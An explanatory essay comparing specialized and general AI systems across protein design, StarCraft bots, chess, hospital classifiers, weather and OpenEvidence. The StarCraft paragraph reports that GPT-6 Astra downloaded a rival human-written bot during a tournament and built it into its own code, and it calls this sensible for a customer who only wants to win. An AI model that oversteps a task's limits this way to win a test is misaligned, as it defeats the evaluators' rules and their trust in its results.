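General models can add more when a task has several steps. In 2025, Kyle Swanson and colleagues used a group of GPT-4o agents to design nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, against newer variants of the coronavirus. The agents chose the tools and planned how to combine them, while AlphaFold-Multimer and two other specialized programs did the molecular calculations. Of the 92 designs the team tested in the laboratory, two bound better to recent variants. The experiment had no comparison group of scientists with the same programs, so it doesn't show how much the agents contributed. Google announced in November 2025 that its Gemini app would use weather forecasts from its specialized WeatherNext 2 model.

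A general model can also write a specialized program. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) describes a test in which each model has an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs of any model, but they won only 7% of their games against three top human-written programs, which people had worked on for years. According to 24tv.ua's *GPT-6 Astra від OpenAI змусили грати у відеогру*, which relays a report by Kotaku, Astra downloaded one of the three, Stardust, during a tournament and added it to its own code. The organizer restored Astra's earlier version, but using Stardust would have been sensible for a customer who only wanted to win.

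### Fit with the hardware conditions

Specialized computers kept their lead when that lead came from something mass-market buyers did not want, the method stayed stable, and someone paid for new designs. The contest systems do not meet the first condition, because millions of customers wanted better programming and reasoning. OpenAI and Google therefore had a strong reason to build the same abilities into their general models. GRAPE lost its lead to graphics processors in much the same way.

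Chess engines meet all three conditions. Few people choose a chatbot for its chess, the rules don't change, and volunteers write Stockfish and donate computer time to test it. Unlike Deep Blue's designers, they can adopt a new search method without making a new chip. The document and hospital classifiers also meet the conditions as long as their owners keep the same categories. No AI developer has much reason to learn one hospital's sorting rules, and the hospital can afford to retune a small model on its own.

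Protein and weather models fit this pattern less neatly. They address stable problems and have wealthy backers, but drug companies and farmers are customers that general AI developers want. These specialized models are protected because a general model can call them, so its developer gains little by spending more to build in the same skill. That could change if the skill became cheap to add, as vector arithmetic did for makers of ordinary processors.

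OpenEvidence is the most useful case to watch because its future is still uncertain. Hospitals are already introducing chatbots built on general models, so mass-market developers want its customers. If the hardware conditions apply, any lead it has should shrink with each new general model. Feng and colleagues have published their questions and answers, so newer models may learn them in training. Repeating the comparison fairly would require new questions from users of both kinds of product and a survey run independently of the developers.
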